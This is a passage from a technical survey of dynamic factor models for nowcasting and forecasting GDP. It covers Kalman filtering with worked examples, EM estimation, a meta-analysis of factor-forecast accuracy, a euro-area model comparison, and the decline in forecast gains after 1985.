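The surprise of +2 could come from the factor or from noise. Its variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the factor and 4 from noise, so the filter attributes one fifth of the surprise to the factor. This fraction, 0.2, is the Kalman gain. The factor estimate rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and its error variance falls from 1 to 0.8. If GDP growth has a loading of 0.5 on the factor, the nowcast rises by 0.2 percentage points.

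A second series then arrives with the same loading and noise variance, and its value is also 2. The model already predicts 0.4 for it, so the surprise is 1.6. The gain is lower too, at 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6, because the forecaster now knows more about the factor. The estimate rises by 0.27, to 0.67, and the nowcast rises by 0.13 points.

The filter forecasts the factor's value for the next month from the factor's own equation. Suppose the autoregressive coefficient is 0.7 and the shock variance is 0.51, which together keep the factor's variance at 1. If only the first series had arrived, the estimate of 0.4 would give a forecast of 0.28 for the next month, with an error variance of 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.51 = 0.90.

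With several factors and series, the prediction step is

$$F_{t|t-1}=AF_{t-1|t-1},\qquad P_{t|t-1}=AP_{t-1|t-1}A'+BB',$$

where P is the covariance matrix of the errors in the factor estimates, and the subscript $t|s$ means an estimate for month t from data up to month s. The update is

$$K_t=P_{t|t-1}\Lambda'\left(\Lambda P_{t|t-1}\Lambda'+R\right)^{-1},$$

$$F_{t|t}=F_{t|t-1}+K_t\left(X_t-\Lambda F_{t|t-1}\right),\qquad P_{t|t}=(I-K_t\Lambda)P_{t|t-1},$$

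where R is the diagonal matrix of the noise variances $\sigma_i^2$.

The Kalman gain depends on which series have arrived but not on their values, so a surprise of 20 moves the factor ten times as far as a surprise of 2. Later models with stochastic volatility relax this by letting the variances change over time.

The filter helps most when few series are available. In the example, a plain average of n such series estimates the factor with an error variance of 4/n. The filter combines the same series with the forecast from earlier months, which lowers the variance to 4/(4 + n).

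| Series available for the month | Error variance, plain average | Error variance, Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.038 |

Averaging a single series would give a factor value of 2, the published figure, although most of that figure is probably noise. The earlier months add almost nothing to the estimate when there are 100 series.

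### Missing values and late releases

Giannone, Reichlin and Small handle the ragged edge by giving every missing value an infinite noise variance. The gain on that value is then zero, so the filter skips it and uses the rest of the month's data. If a month has no data at all, the filter returns the forecast from the factor equation, so the same procedure produces both nowcasts and forecasts of later quarters.

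Late figures also contain information about months that have already passed. The Kalman smoother uses them by working backwards from the last month, T:

$$F_{t|T}=F_{t|t}+P_{t|t}A'P_{t+1|t}^{-1}\left(F_{t+1|T}-AF_{t|t}\right).$$

Suppose the factor has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7. Its January estimate is 0.4, with an error variance of 0.8, and its February forecast is 0.28, with an error variance of 0.90. If the February data raise February's estimate by 0.5, to 0.78, the smoother raises January's by 0.8 × 0.7/0.90 × 0.5, or 0.31, because strong February data suggest that January was stronger than it first looked. This revision affects the GDP estimate because quarterly growth depends on all the months in the quarter and some before it.

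### From monthly to quarterly growth

Quarterly GDP is the sum of output in three months. If the three months are of similar size, the logarithm of the quarterly total is approximately a constant plus the average of the three monthly logarithms. Let $g_t$ be the growth in month t of an unobserved monthly GDP series. Subtracting the previous quarter's average from this quarter's gives

$$y_t\approx\tfrac13g_t+\tfrac23g_{t-1}+g_{t-2}+\tfrac23g_{t-3}+\tfrac13g_{t-4}.$$

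Mariano and Murasawa used this approximation in 2003 to combine monthly and quarterly series in one factor model. It computes first-quarter growth as a weighted sum of monthly growth rates, with weights of 1/3 on March, 2/3 on February, 1 on January, 2/3 on December and 1/3 on November. The weights add up to 3, so steady monthly growth of 0.2% gives quarterly growth of 0.6%.

The timing of growth within a quarter therefore affects the quarterly rate. If output jumps by 0.9% in January and doesn't change in any other month, first-quarter growth is 0.9%. If the jump comes in March, first-quarter growth is only 0.3%, and the other 0.6% appears in the second quarter. A third of the total weight falls on the previous November and December, so part of first-quarter growth is already determined when the quarter begins.

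One way to use these weights is to include GDP in the panel as a monthly series with values only in March, June, September and December. The GDP equation then contains five months of factors, and the filter skips the missing GDP values in the other eight months. Giannone and colleagues instead transform the monthly indicators beforehand, so that each corresponds to a quarterly quantity at the end of a quarter. They can then regress GDP growth on the factors for the last month of each quarter.

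Transforming the indicators makes their errors correlated over time. If the monthly errors are independent, weighting them by 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 produces a correlation of 0.84 between neighbouring months. The model assumes this correlation is zero, so the method has to work even when that assumption is false.

### Estimating the model in two steps

The filter needs values for the loadings, the noise variances and the factor equation. To estimate them, Giannone and colleagues first cut the panel off at the last month for which every series is available, extract principal components from this complete panel, and regress each series on the components. The regressions give the loadings and noise variances, and a vector autoregression of the components gives A and B. In the second step, they run the Kalman smoother with these values on the full panel, including the ragged edge.

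Doz, Giannone and Reichlin (2011), in *A two-step estimator for large approximate dynamic factor models*, proved that the resulting factors are consistent in large panels. The smoother also improves on plain principal components by using the factors' dynamics and by giving noisy series less weight, much as the generalized principal components of Forni and colleagues do.

### Quasi-maximum likelihood and the EM steps

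Unlike the two-step method, maximum likelihood uses the smoothed factors to improve the loadings, because it estimates the parameters and factors together. With 200 series and two factors, a direct numerical search is impractical because it would have to estimate 400 loadings and 200 noise variances. Doz, Giannone and Reichlin (2012), in *A Quasi–Maximum Likelihood Approach for Large, Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, showed that maximum likelihood is nonetheless feasible and consistent in large panels. "Quasi" means that the likelihood is based on a simpler model than the one that generated the data, in this case one with independent errors.

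The calculation uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Stock and Watson used to fill gaps in their panel. Here the algorithm alternates between the Kalman smoother and a set of regressions, usually starting from the principal-components estimates.

In the E-step, the smoother takes the current parameters and calculates each month's factor, $F_{t|T}$, its error variance, $P_{t|T}$, and the covariance between the errors of neighbouring months, $C_t$. In the M-step, these quantities give new parameters. With one factor, the new loading and noise variance of series i are

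$$\lambda_i=\frac{\sum_tF_{t|T}X_{it}}{\sum_t\left(F_{t|T}^2+P_{t|T}\right)},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1T\sum_t\left[\left(X_{it}-\lambda_iF_{t|T}\right)^2+\lambda_i^2P_{t|T}\right],$$

and the new autoregressive coefficient is

$$A=\frac{\sum_t\left(F_{t|T}F_{t-1|T}+C_t\right)}{\sum_t\left(F_{t-1|T}^2+P_{t-1|T}\right)}.$$

These are ordinary regression formulas with corrections for the uncertainty about the factor. Suppose the smoothed factor's square averages 0.9, its product with the series averages 0.45, and its error variance is 0.1. A regression that treated the smoothed factor as exact would give a loading of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, while the M-step gives 0.45/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.45.

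The forecaster repeats the two steps until the likelihood hardly changes, then runs the smoother once more. If the algorithm starts from principal components, the two-step estimator is equivalent to stopping after the first run of the smoother. The M-step treats each series separately, so 200 series require 200 small regressions. It can also impose restrictions, such as allowing a factor to affect only the real series.

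Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Barigozzi and Luciani (2019), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Inference of Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, prove that this problem and the error from stopping after a finite number of rounds become negligible as N and T grow. They also prove a tighter bound on the error in the estimated factors than Doz and colleagues had. Apart from logarithmic terms, the earlier bound shrinks with the larger of $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/T^{1/4}$. When the second term is larger, halving the bound could take 16 times as many months. Barigozzi and Luciani replace $1/T^{1/4}$ with $1/T$, so the overall rate matches the known rate for principal components.

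### Why the wrong likelihood still works

A likelihood based on a false assumption about the errors can still recover the factors. The assumption mainly affects the weights on the series, and many different sets of weights average out the noise in a large panel.

For example, suppose N series have loadings of 1 and noise variances of 4, and the forecast from earlier months again has an error variance of 1. A filter built for independent errors estimates the factor as the sum of the surprises divided by N + 4, with a calculated error variance of 4/(N + 4). The true error variance depends on how the errors are correlated. The table uses the correlation patterns from the earlier averaging example.

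| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the filter reports | 0.286 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| True variance, covariance 0.5 within groups of five | 0.388 | 0.057 | 0.006 |
| True variance, covariance 0.5 between every pair | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.500 |

As with the plain average, the true variance falls towards zero when the errors are correlated only within small groups, but not when every pair has the same nonzero covariance.

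Barigozzi and Luciani's proof relies on the same distinction. If $\tau_{ij}$ is the covariance between the errors of series i and j, the size of what the likelihood ignores is

$$\frac1N\left(\sum_{i\neq j}\tau_{ij}^2\right)^{1/2}\le\frac{M}{\sqrt N},$$

where M is an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance matrix. In the example with groups of five, the left side is exactly $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.1 with 100 series. When every pair has a covariance of 0.5, the left side stays near 0.5 and no fixed M exists.

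The filter's reported standard errors are too small, which makes confidence intervals too narrow. With 100 series in groups of five, the true standard error is about 22% larger than the reported one. Barigozzi and Luciani give standard errors that allow for the correlation.

Correlation over time in the errors is also harmless in a large enough panel, since the errors still average out across series within each month, but it can matter at the ragged edge. If one series stays above the level the factor implies, a filter that assumes errors are independent from month to month will count each high figure as new evidence that the factor has risen.

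Doz and Fuleky describe two ways to model this persistence. One is to add every idiosyncratic component to the list of unobserved variables, which makes the filter much larger. The other is to subtract the predictable part of the noise from each series. If $e_{it}=\delta_ie_{i,t-1}+\nu_{it}$, then

$$X_{it}-\delta_iX_{i,t-1}=\lambda_iF_t-\delta_i\lambda_iF_{t-1}+\nu_{it},$$

and the remaining error is uncorrelated over time. This keeps the filter small but is awkward when the previous month's value is missing. A collapsed factor model instead saves computation by compressing the panel before it runs the filter.

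### How much the filter adds to principal components

Barigozzi, Fresoli and Ruiz (2026), in *Mean Square Errors of factors extracted using principal components, linear projections*, compare the accuracy of different ways to estimate a factor. To isolate the differences, they treat the loadings, noise variances and factor dynamics as known. Principal components estimation is then a least-squares regression of each month's data on the loadings. A linear projection also uses the factor's mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the Kalman filter uses information from earlier months in addition.

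The table shows mean squared errors from 1,000 simulations with one factor of variance 1 and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.7. The series differ greatly in noise, and their errors are correlated. The last three methods allow for the unequal noise but ignore the correlation.

| Method | N = 50 | N = 150 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.384 | 0.159 | 0.070 |
| Least squares, weighted by noise variance | 0.209 | 0.099 | 0.040 |
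| Linear projection | 0.173 | 0.091 | 0.039 |
| Kalman filter | 0.155 | 0.085 | 0.038 |

Most of the Kalman filter's improvement over principal components comes from giving noisy series less weight. Using information from earlier months lowers the filter's error relative to the linear projection by about 10% with 50 series and 3% with 500. This gain is much larger when the factor is very persistent, with a coefficient of 0.97. Barigozzi and colleagues recommend the Kalman filter with unequal noise variances when N is small or moderate.

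They also derive these errors from formulas and say that the results coincide with the simulations, but for the Kalman filter in this experiment they do not match exactly. With 50 series, the formula gives 0.143, which is below the 0.150 for a filter that uses the true error correlations. No linear filter can have a smaller error than the one with the true correlations, so the simulated values are more reliable here.

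The simulated panels have no missing observations, so the simulations probably understate the filter's value for nowcasting. Only 11 of the 35 releases in Giannone and colleagues' calendar refer to the month in which they appear, and the earliest of these is the Philadelphia survey, on the third Thursday. A panel of 200 series therefore has data for only a small number of its series in the latest month.

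### Splitting a revision among the releases

Because the filter responds only to surprises, one can divide each change in the nowcast among the releases that caused it. If the parameters and earlier data don't change, the revision is

$$\hat y^{new}-\hat y^{old}=\sum_jb_j\left(x_j-\hat x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is a published figure, $\hat x_j$ is the model's prediction of it, and $b_j$ is a weight that reflects the gain and the GDP loading. A good figure can therefore lower the nowcast, if the model expected a better one. In practice, revisions to earlier data and re-estimated parameters add further terms. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's system publishes contributions of this kind.

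Each series' contribution to the nowcast depends on the order of the releases. In the earlier example of two series with noise variances of 4, suppose the first comes in at +2 and the second at −1. If they arrive together, each has a gain of 1/6, and they contribute +0.17 and −0.08 points. If the first arrives alone, it contributes +0.20. The model then predicts +0.4 for the second, so the surprise is −1.4 and the contribution is −0.12. The total is +0.08 either way.

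A release can be influential because it is closely related to GDP or because it comes early. If two releases contain the same information, only the first changes the nowcast. An earlier version of the paper, *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2005), separates the contribution of timeliness from that of economic content. It finds that the Philadelphia surveys have a large effect on nowcasts of both inflation and real activity.

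### The evaluation for 1995–2004

The panel begins in January 1982 and contains about 200 series that Federal Reserve staff follow when forecasting. Giannone and colleagues grouped the 35 releases into 15 blocks per month and used two factors and two shocks. They made nowcasts for each quarter from 1995 to 2004, re-estimating the model with only the months and series that would have been available at each date. But the figures came from a March 2005 database, so the test reproduces the publication delays but not the revisions.

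The main benchmark is a forecast of constant growth, not an autoregression. The second comparison is with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts in the middle of each quarter. To match its timing, the model used data up to the employment report in the first week of the quarter's second month. These are the MSEs relative to the constant-growth forecast:

| Horizon | Factor model | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
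|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| One quarter ahead | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two quarters | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Three quarters | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Four quarters | 1.18 | 1.36 |

For the current quarter, the factor model's typical error was only about 5% smaller than that of a forecast that used none of the 200 series. Beyond the current quarter, both the factor model and the professional forecasters did worse than a forecast of constant growth.

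The model's lead over the survey is too small to mean much with only 40 quarters, and the model had the advantage of revised data, while the professional forecasters had only the figures published at the time. Giannone and colleagues report that using the GDP figures then available did not change their results qualitatively, but they had no archived editions of the whole panel. It is still impressive that a mechanical model roughly matched the professionals.

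The results by release show more clearly what the filter adds. In the first month of the quarter, the factor model was less accurate than the constant-growth forecast, and the industrial production release, which refers to the previous month, made the model's forecast worse. The model became more accurate than the benchmark only after the employment report released in the second month, which has the first official figures on activity in the current quarter. Its error then fell as data arrived, though the relative MSE never went below 0.6.

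The block with the Philadelphia survey had the largest effect in the full-sample estimates and a large effect out of sample. It consists of nine survey series and two on residential construction, and is the first block released each month that contains data on the current month. Industrial production measures output directly but did not improve the nowcasts, because earlier releases had already supplied most of its information. The calendar probably understates the value of financial data, because Giannone and colleagues enter them as monthly averages that become available only at the end of the month.

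The test does not show how the model would have performed against an autoregression. Giannone and colleagues left past GDP growth out of the bridge equation because the factors seemed to capture most of its dynamics. The equation's residuals had an autocorrelation of −0.01 at one quarter and 0.22 at two quarters, and only the latter was significant, though marginally. This suggests that an autoregressive term would have added little to the nowcast, but the evidence comes from the equation's fit over the whole sample rather than from its forecasts.

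## Forty-six studies pooled, and a contest on euro-area GDP

The tests described so far give different estimates of how much factors help, and each covers only a few targets, methods and periods. Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006), in *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, pooled 45,111 results from 46 studies and found that factor forecasts of output were on average about 1% more accurate than competing forecasts. Hindrayanto, Koopman and de Winter (2014), in *Nowcasting and Forecasting Economic Growth in the Euro Area using Principal Components*, reported gains of up to 77% over an autoregression. These findings are compatible because the two papers use different measures, benchmarks and forecast dates.

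### The average gain

Each pooled result is a relative RMSE, which Eickmeier and Ziegler calculated if a study reported a different measure. "Output" means real activity in general, including industrial production, employment and retail sales as well as GDP. After they removed outliers, 18,910 results on output remained, with relative RMSEs between 0.525 and 1.454.

| Benchmark | Results for output | Mean relative RMSE | Median |
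|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 274 | 0.879 | 0.843 |
| One equation with a few indicators | 1,919 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| Vector autoregression | 1,311 | 0.945 | 0.927 |
| ARIMA, usually a plain autoregression | 3,840 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Other methods for large panels | 11,566 | 1.010 | 1.005 |
| All | 18,910 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

The overall average is a poor guide to how much factors add to a small model, because 61% of the results compare factor models with other methods that also use large panels. The ARIMA row is closest to the benchmark used elsewhere in this field. Its median of 0.970 corresponds to a relative MSE of 0.94, a far smaller gain than Stock and Watson reported for industrial production at 12 months, where the relative MSE was 0.57. The ARIMA ratios vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.171. If they were normally distributed, about 42% of them would be above 1, meaning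 that the autoregression forecast better.

### What went with better forecasts

Studies differ in many ways at once, so Eickmeier and Ziegler regressed the ratios on the features of each forecast:

$$\text{relative RMSE}_j=\mu+\phi'M_j+\eta_j.$$

Here $M_j$ lists the features of result j, such as the country, horizon, panel size and estimation method. Each coefficient in φ is the difference in the ratio associated with one feature, holding the others fixed. A negative coefficient means the factor model did better with that feature. The table gives the main coefficients for output, from 17,222 results, with t-statistics calculated in three ways.

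| Feature | Coefficient | t, results independent | t, clustered by study | t, clustered by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area instead of US | +0.07 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Horizon longer by one quarter | +0.01 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Logarithm of the number of series | −0.01 | −4.0 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| Rolling instead of recursive estimation | −0.10 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Generalized estimator instead of static principal components | −0.08 | −9.8 | −5.7 | −8.1 |
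| Developer of the method among the authors | −0.04 | −6.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Published study | −0.01 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Larger panels did better, but doubling the number of series lowers the ratio by only about 0.007. The horizon result surprised Eickmeier and Ziegler because earlier work had found the common component of output to be more persistent than the idiosyncratic one, which should favour factor models at longer horizons.

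Rolling estimation had an advantage of 10 percentage points, the largest effect of any choice about the estimation sample. Eickmeier and Ziegler attributed it to structural breaks, since a rolling window drops data from before a break sooner. But when they enlarged the meta-analysis to 52 studies, rolling estimation made output forecasts 5 points worse, and the advantage of the generalized estimator fell from 8 points to 4. Only about 5% of the results in the enlarged meta-analysis used a rolling window, so a few studies could change the sign of the effect. The abstract of the journal version, *How successful are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* (2008), doesn't mention rolling estimation and concludes only that the estimation technique "may matter".

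The regression explains just 13% of the variation in the ratios, and it has no variable for the period in which each forecast was tested. If most rolling forecasts covered a decade when factor models did well, the coefficient would partly reflect that.

### Thousands of results from a few datasets

The 46 studies used only 31 datasets, and 13 of the studies used Stock and Watson's American panel or a slightly modified version. Two forecasts from the same panel use nearly the same factors and miss the same recessions. If the autoregression did badly in one of those recessions, every factor model in the study will compare well with it.

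Extra results from one dataset soon add little information, just as extra series add little to an average when they share an error. If 100 results have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average is only about as precise as the average of two independent results. With 100 such results from each of 31 datasets, the 3,100 results would contain about as much information as 61 independent ones.

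If all 18,910 output results were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.001, and the headline average of 0.988 would be about 12 standard errors below 1. If they held only as much information as 61 independent results, the standard error would be 0.018, and 0.988 would be indistinguishable from 1. Even the ARIMA average of 0.967 would be only 1.5 standard errors below 1. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the true figure would have to be very low for the original significance tests to be right.

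The studies also contribute very different numbers of results. One paper, by Lin and Tsay, supplied more than 8,800, over half of those in the output regression, while another supplied three. To address this, Eickmeier and Ziegler re-estimated the regression with equal total weight on each study, and then on each dataset. They also calculated clustered standard errors, which allow results from the same study or dataset to be correlated. The coefficients for the euro area, the horizon, rolling estimation and the generalized estimator remained significant, while panel size did not. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when a few clusters dominate, so these t-statistics may still overstate significance.

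Weighting each study equally also changed the estimate for the baseline case, a principal-components forecast of American output compared with an ARIMA model. The predicted ratio was 0.97 when each result had equal weight and 1.01 when each study did. The small average gain over an autoregression therefore depends partly on which studies reported the most results.

Eickmeier and Ziegler tested for two kinds of bias. Journals might prefer results that favour factor models, so Eickmeier and Ziegler compared published and unpublished studies and found no significant difference for output. Researchers might also favour methods they invented, so the pair marked every result from a study written or co-written by a developer of the method, such as Stock, Watson, Forni or Reichlin. In studies comparing several methods, they marked only the results for the developer's own method.

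Developers' output ratios were 4 points lower, which is more than the average gain over ARIMA models. Developers may have reported results selectively, or they may be better at choosing settings for their own methods. The difference was not significant at the 5% level with clustered standard errors, and for inflation, developers reported results 4 points worse.

### The euro-area contest

Comparing several models on the same data avoids some of these problems. Hindrayanto and colleagues forecast quarterly GDP growth from 1992 to 2012 for the euro area, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. They used up to 52 monthly series on production, prices, financial conditions and surveys, defined the same way in every country, and dropped any series that began after 1986.

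For each quarter they made eleven monthly forecasts. For growth in the third quarter of 2012, for example, they made the first on 4 January and the last on 4 November, about ten days before the first official figure. Forecasts from January to March were two quarters ahead, those from April to June one quarter ahead, and those from July to September nowcasts. The last two were backcasts, which estimate growth in a quarter that has ended but has no GDP figure yet. The test reproduced publication delays but used revised data as available in March 2013. The benchmark was an AR(2), and they estimated all models recursively.

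The contest has three factor models:

- **Principal components.** This is Stock and Watson's direct regression, with two lags of GDP growth. It extracts factors only from months for which every series is available, so it discards the newest surveys.
- **The large state-space model.** Bańbura and Rünstler developed it from Giannone, Reichlin and Small's nowcasting model. The Kalman filter runs on the whole panel and skips missing values. Hindrayanto and colleagues added autoregressive terms for GDP.
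- **The collapsed dynamic factor model.** Bräuning and Koopman proposed this smaller model, which compresses the panel into principal components before it runs the filter.

The compression works because principal components are weighted sums of the series. If $X_t=\Lambda F_t+e_t$, and the weights A satisfy $A\Lambda=I$, then

$$\hat F_t=AX_t=F_t+Ae_t.$$

About 50 equations for the individual series thus become one equation per factor. The collapsed model treats $\hat F_t$ as a noisy measurement of the true factors, and adds GDP:

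$$\hat F_t=F_t+v_t,\qquad y^*_t=\Gamma F_t+\psi_t.$$

Here $v_t=Ae_t$ is measurement noise, and $y^*_t$ is an unobserved monthly series for GDP growth over the previous three months, with its mean subtracted. Quarterly growth is the average of $y^*_t$ over the quarter's three months, which implies the same weights on monthly growth as Mariano and Murasawa's formula. The term $\psi_t$ is the part of GDP growth that the panel does not share. Both $\psi_t$ and the factors follow autoregressions with two lags.

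With two factors, this model has 12 unknown parameters, while a two-factor model of 50 series has 100 loadings plus other parameters. Maximum likelihood can therefore estimate all 12 together, using both GDP and the panel. Hindrayanto and colleagues estimate the large model's parameters in separate steps, so the GDP data do not affect the loadings of the other series.

Compressing the panel into principal components requires a complete panel. Hindrayanto and colleagues therefore fill the ragged edge first, fitting an AR(2) plus noise to each series and extrapolating it to the latest month. This keeps the newest surveys but doesn't use them to predict the missing series. Suppose a recession begins and half the series, already published, are at −2. If the separate autoregressions fill in the other half at −0.5, the plain average is −1.25. The large model would leave out the missing half and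 estimate a factor closer to −2. Despite this drawback, the collapsed model was usually more accurate than the large one.

### Results by country

These are the collapsed model's MSEs relative to the AR(2) for 1992–2012:

| | Two quarters ahead | One quarter ahead | Nowcast | Backcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Germany | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
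| Italy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Spain | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Netherlands | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The collapsed model had or tied for the lowest ratio in 23 of these 24 cases. Part of its gain comes from averaging. Hindrayanto and colleagues averaged the forecasts from versions with one, two, three and four factors. The averaged euro-area backcast had a ratio of 0.38, while the single versions ranged from 0.43 to 0.49. The benchmark is a single, unaveraged AR(2).

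The reported maximum of 77% is for backcasts of euro-area growth in 2008–12, which had a ratio of 0.23, compared with 0.59 in 1992–2007. The later period has only 20 quarters and includes the financial crisis. Measured by RMSE, the gain in that period is 52%, with a typical error of 0.43 percentage points instead of 0.89.

Differences between countries were larger before the crisis. Averaged over all horizons, the collapsed model's ratio for 1992–2007 was 0.69 for the euro area, 0.73 for Italy, 0.88 for Germany, 0.94 for the Netherlands, 0.98 for Spain and 1.06 for France. None of the three factor models beat the autoregression for France on this average. The autoregression's errors were smallest for France, which left less to improve.

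The euro area's ratio was much lower than the five-country average of 0.92, probably because country-specific shocks partly cancel in the aggregate, just as idiosyncratic errors cancel in an average of many series. Data quality may also explain some of the differences. The rule on starting dates removed stock prices and all five industrial confidence series from Spain's panel. Spain's GDP series began in 2000, so Hindrayanto and colleagues extended it backwards with older releases.

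The ranking of the models is less certain than the ranking of the countries. Hindrayanto and colleagues say that conventional significance tests could not distinguish the models in practice. Results also depend on details of implementation. The large model's ratio for Spanish nowcasts was 0.93 in their February 2014 version and 1.12 in the August version, which estimated the model's autoregressive terms differently.

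The journal version, *Forecasting and nowcasting economic growth in the euro area using factor models* (2016), compares four factor models and concludes that they consistently outperformed the autoregression before and during the crisis. In the 2014 results, however, plain principal components failed to beat the autoregression in 14 of 24 combinations of region and horizon for 1992–2007.

### How much comes from data within the quarter

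On 4 November, an autoregression forecasts third-quarter growth from GDP up to the second quarter. The factor models also use surveys and financial data for July to September, and some of the production figures. Some of their advantage therefore comes from having newer information, and that part is not evidence that factors are a good way to use it.

Multiplying the published ratios by the benchmark's errors gives an estimate of how much. The next table compares the collapsed model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts, made before the quarter began, with both models' backcasts, made after it ended. The figures are MSEs for 1992–2012, in squared percentage points.

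| | Collapsed model, before the quarter | AR(2), after the quarter | Collapsed model, after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Germany | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| France | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Italy | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Spain | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Netherlands | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

For the euro area, the collapsed model was slightly more accurate before the quarter began than the autoregression was after it ended. This early advantage accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.20 gap between the two models' backcasts, and the other four fifths came from data released later. The share from later data was about three quarters in Germany and half in the Netherlands. In France and Spain, the factor model had no advantage until the later data arrived. For the euro area in 1992–2007 alone, the share from later data was about half.

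These shares are upper limits for data on the quarter itself, because the later releases also include GDP and monthly figures for the preceding quarters. Two quarters ahead, the model has no data on the target quarter but still has the advantage of newer data. In early January, for example, the latest GDP figure is for the third quarter of the previous year, while the surveys run to December, so the euro-area ratio of 0.74 at that horizon partly reflects newer data.

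A better test would add some of the same timely data, such as two or three surveys, to the benchmark autoregression. The contest has no such benchmark, so it is stronger evidence for the value of monthly data than for the value of a large panel.

### Reconciling the two

The 1% gain from the pooled studies is in RMSE, averaged over all targets, horizons and rivals, most of which also used large panels. The 77% gain is in MSE, for the single most favourable combination of region, horizon and period. The collapsed model's average gain over all regions and horizons, 26% in MSE or about 14% in RMSE, is a fairer summary of the contest.

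The remaining gap is mostly due to timing and period. The pooled studies date from 2006 or earlier, so none covers the financial crisis. Eickmeier and Ziegler also left out a German study that combined monthly and quarterly data, as did the forecasts with the largest gains in the contest.

The two papers report similar results where their forecasts are comparable. The pooled regression's baseline relative RMSE is 0.97 for American output, and the euro-area coefficient adds 0.07. This implies a relative RMSE of 1.04, or a relative MSE of about 1.08, for a principal-components forecast of euro-area output. In the contest, plain principal components had a relative MSE of 1.09 for the euro area two quarters ahead in 1992–2007, and an average of 1.08 across the five countries. The match is partly luck, since the coefficients are rounded and the horizons may differ, but both sets of results suggest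 that principal components did not beat an autoregression for euro-area output before the crisis unless the forecaster also used newer data or a better model.

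## Factor forecasts before and after 1985

In the mid-1980s, factor models lost most of their advantage in forecasting American real activity. The gains that Stock and Watson reported for 1970–98 therefore average a period when the models forecast well with one when they forecast poorly. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico documented the loss using 131 monthly series in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (2009). For industrial production 12 months ahead, adding factors to an autoregression cut the mean squared error by more than half before 1985 and raised it by about a quarter afterwards.

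### The loss of accuracy

The forecasts run from January 1970 to December 2003 and use revised data. For each forecast, D'Agostino and colleagues estimated everything, including the factors, on the latest ten years of data. Their benchmark is a forecast of constant growth, equal to the average over those ten years. Their factor-augmented autoregression has three factors. They split the results at 1985 because American output and inflation became much less volatile around then, a change economists call the Great Moderation.

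The table gives MSEs relative to the constant forecast at 12 months. For unemployment, the target is the change in the rate.

| Target | Autoregression, 1971–84 | With factors, 1971–84 | Autoregression, 1985–2002 | With factors, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Unemployment | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
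| Employment | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Dividing one ratio by the other compares the factor model directly with the autoregression. For industrial production, the result is 0.45 before 1985 and 1.24 after. For employment it was also 1.24 after 1985, but there the factor model still beat constant growth comfortably, and the autoregression had improved even more. For unemployment, the factors kept a small advantage at 12 months and a larger one at six, where the ratio to the autoregression was 0.88. For personal income at three months, that ratio was 0.85 in both periods.

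After 1985, the factor model's typical error in forecasting industrial production growth 12 months ahead fell from 4.3 percentage points to 3.7, while the autoregression's fell from 6.4 to 3.3. Growth had become easier to forecast with simple methods, but the factor model benefited much less from this change.

A full-sample average hides the change after 1985 because it gives more weight to volatile years. About three quarters of the constant-growth forecast's squared error for 1971–2002 came from the years before 1985. The factor model's squared error over the whole period was therefore 0.63 times that of the constant-growth forecast, even though the factor model did worse from 1985 to 2002.

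Professional forecasters also lost much of their advantage over the constant-growth benchmark, which suggests that the cause was not peculiar to factor models. D'Agostino and colleagues examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings. For this comparison, they built the benchmark from real-time data. For output growth over four quarters, the Greenbook's relative MSE rose from 0.42 in 1975–84 to 0.89 in 1985–99, and the survey's rose from 0.46 to 0.74. Their conclusion that the forecasters' advantage "virtually vanished" is too strong for output. None of the later ratios was significantly below 1, but with only 60 quarters of overlapping forecasts, even a real 26% reduction in MSE would be hard to detect.

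### Do short estimation windows explain it?

A ten-year window puts a model with more coefficients at a disadvantage. Suppose the three factors have no predictive power, each has a monthly autocorrelation of 0.9, and the monthly shocks to growth are independent. Because the 12-month targets overlap, the three extra coefficients would add about 23% to the MSE in a ten-year window, or roughly 8% each, but only 6% in total with 35 years of data. Estimation noise alone could therefore produce a ratio close to the 1.24 for industrial production.

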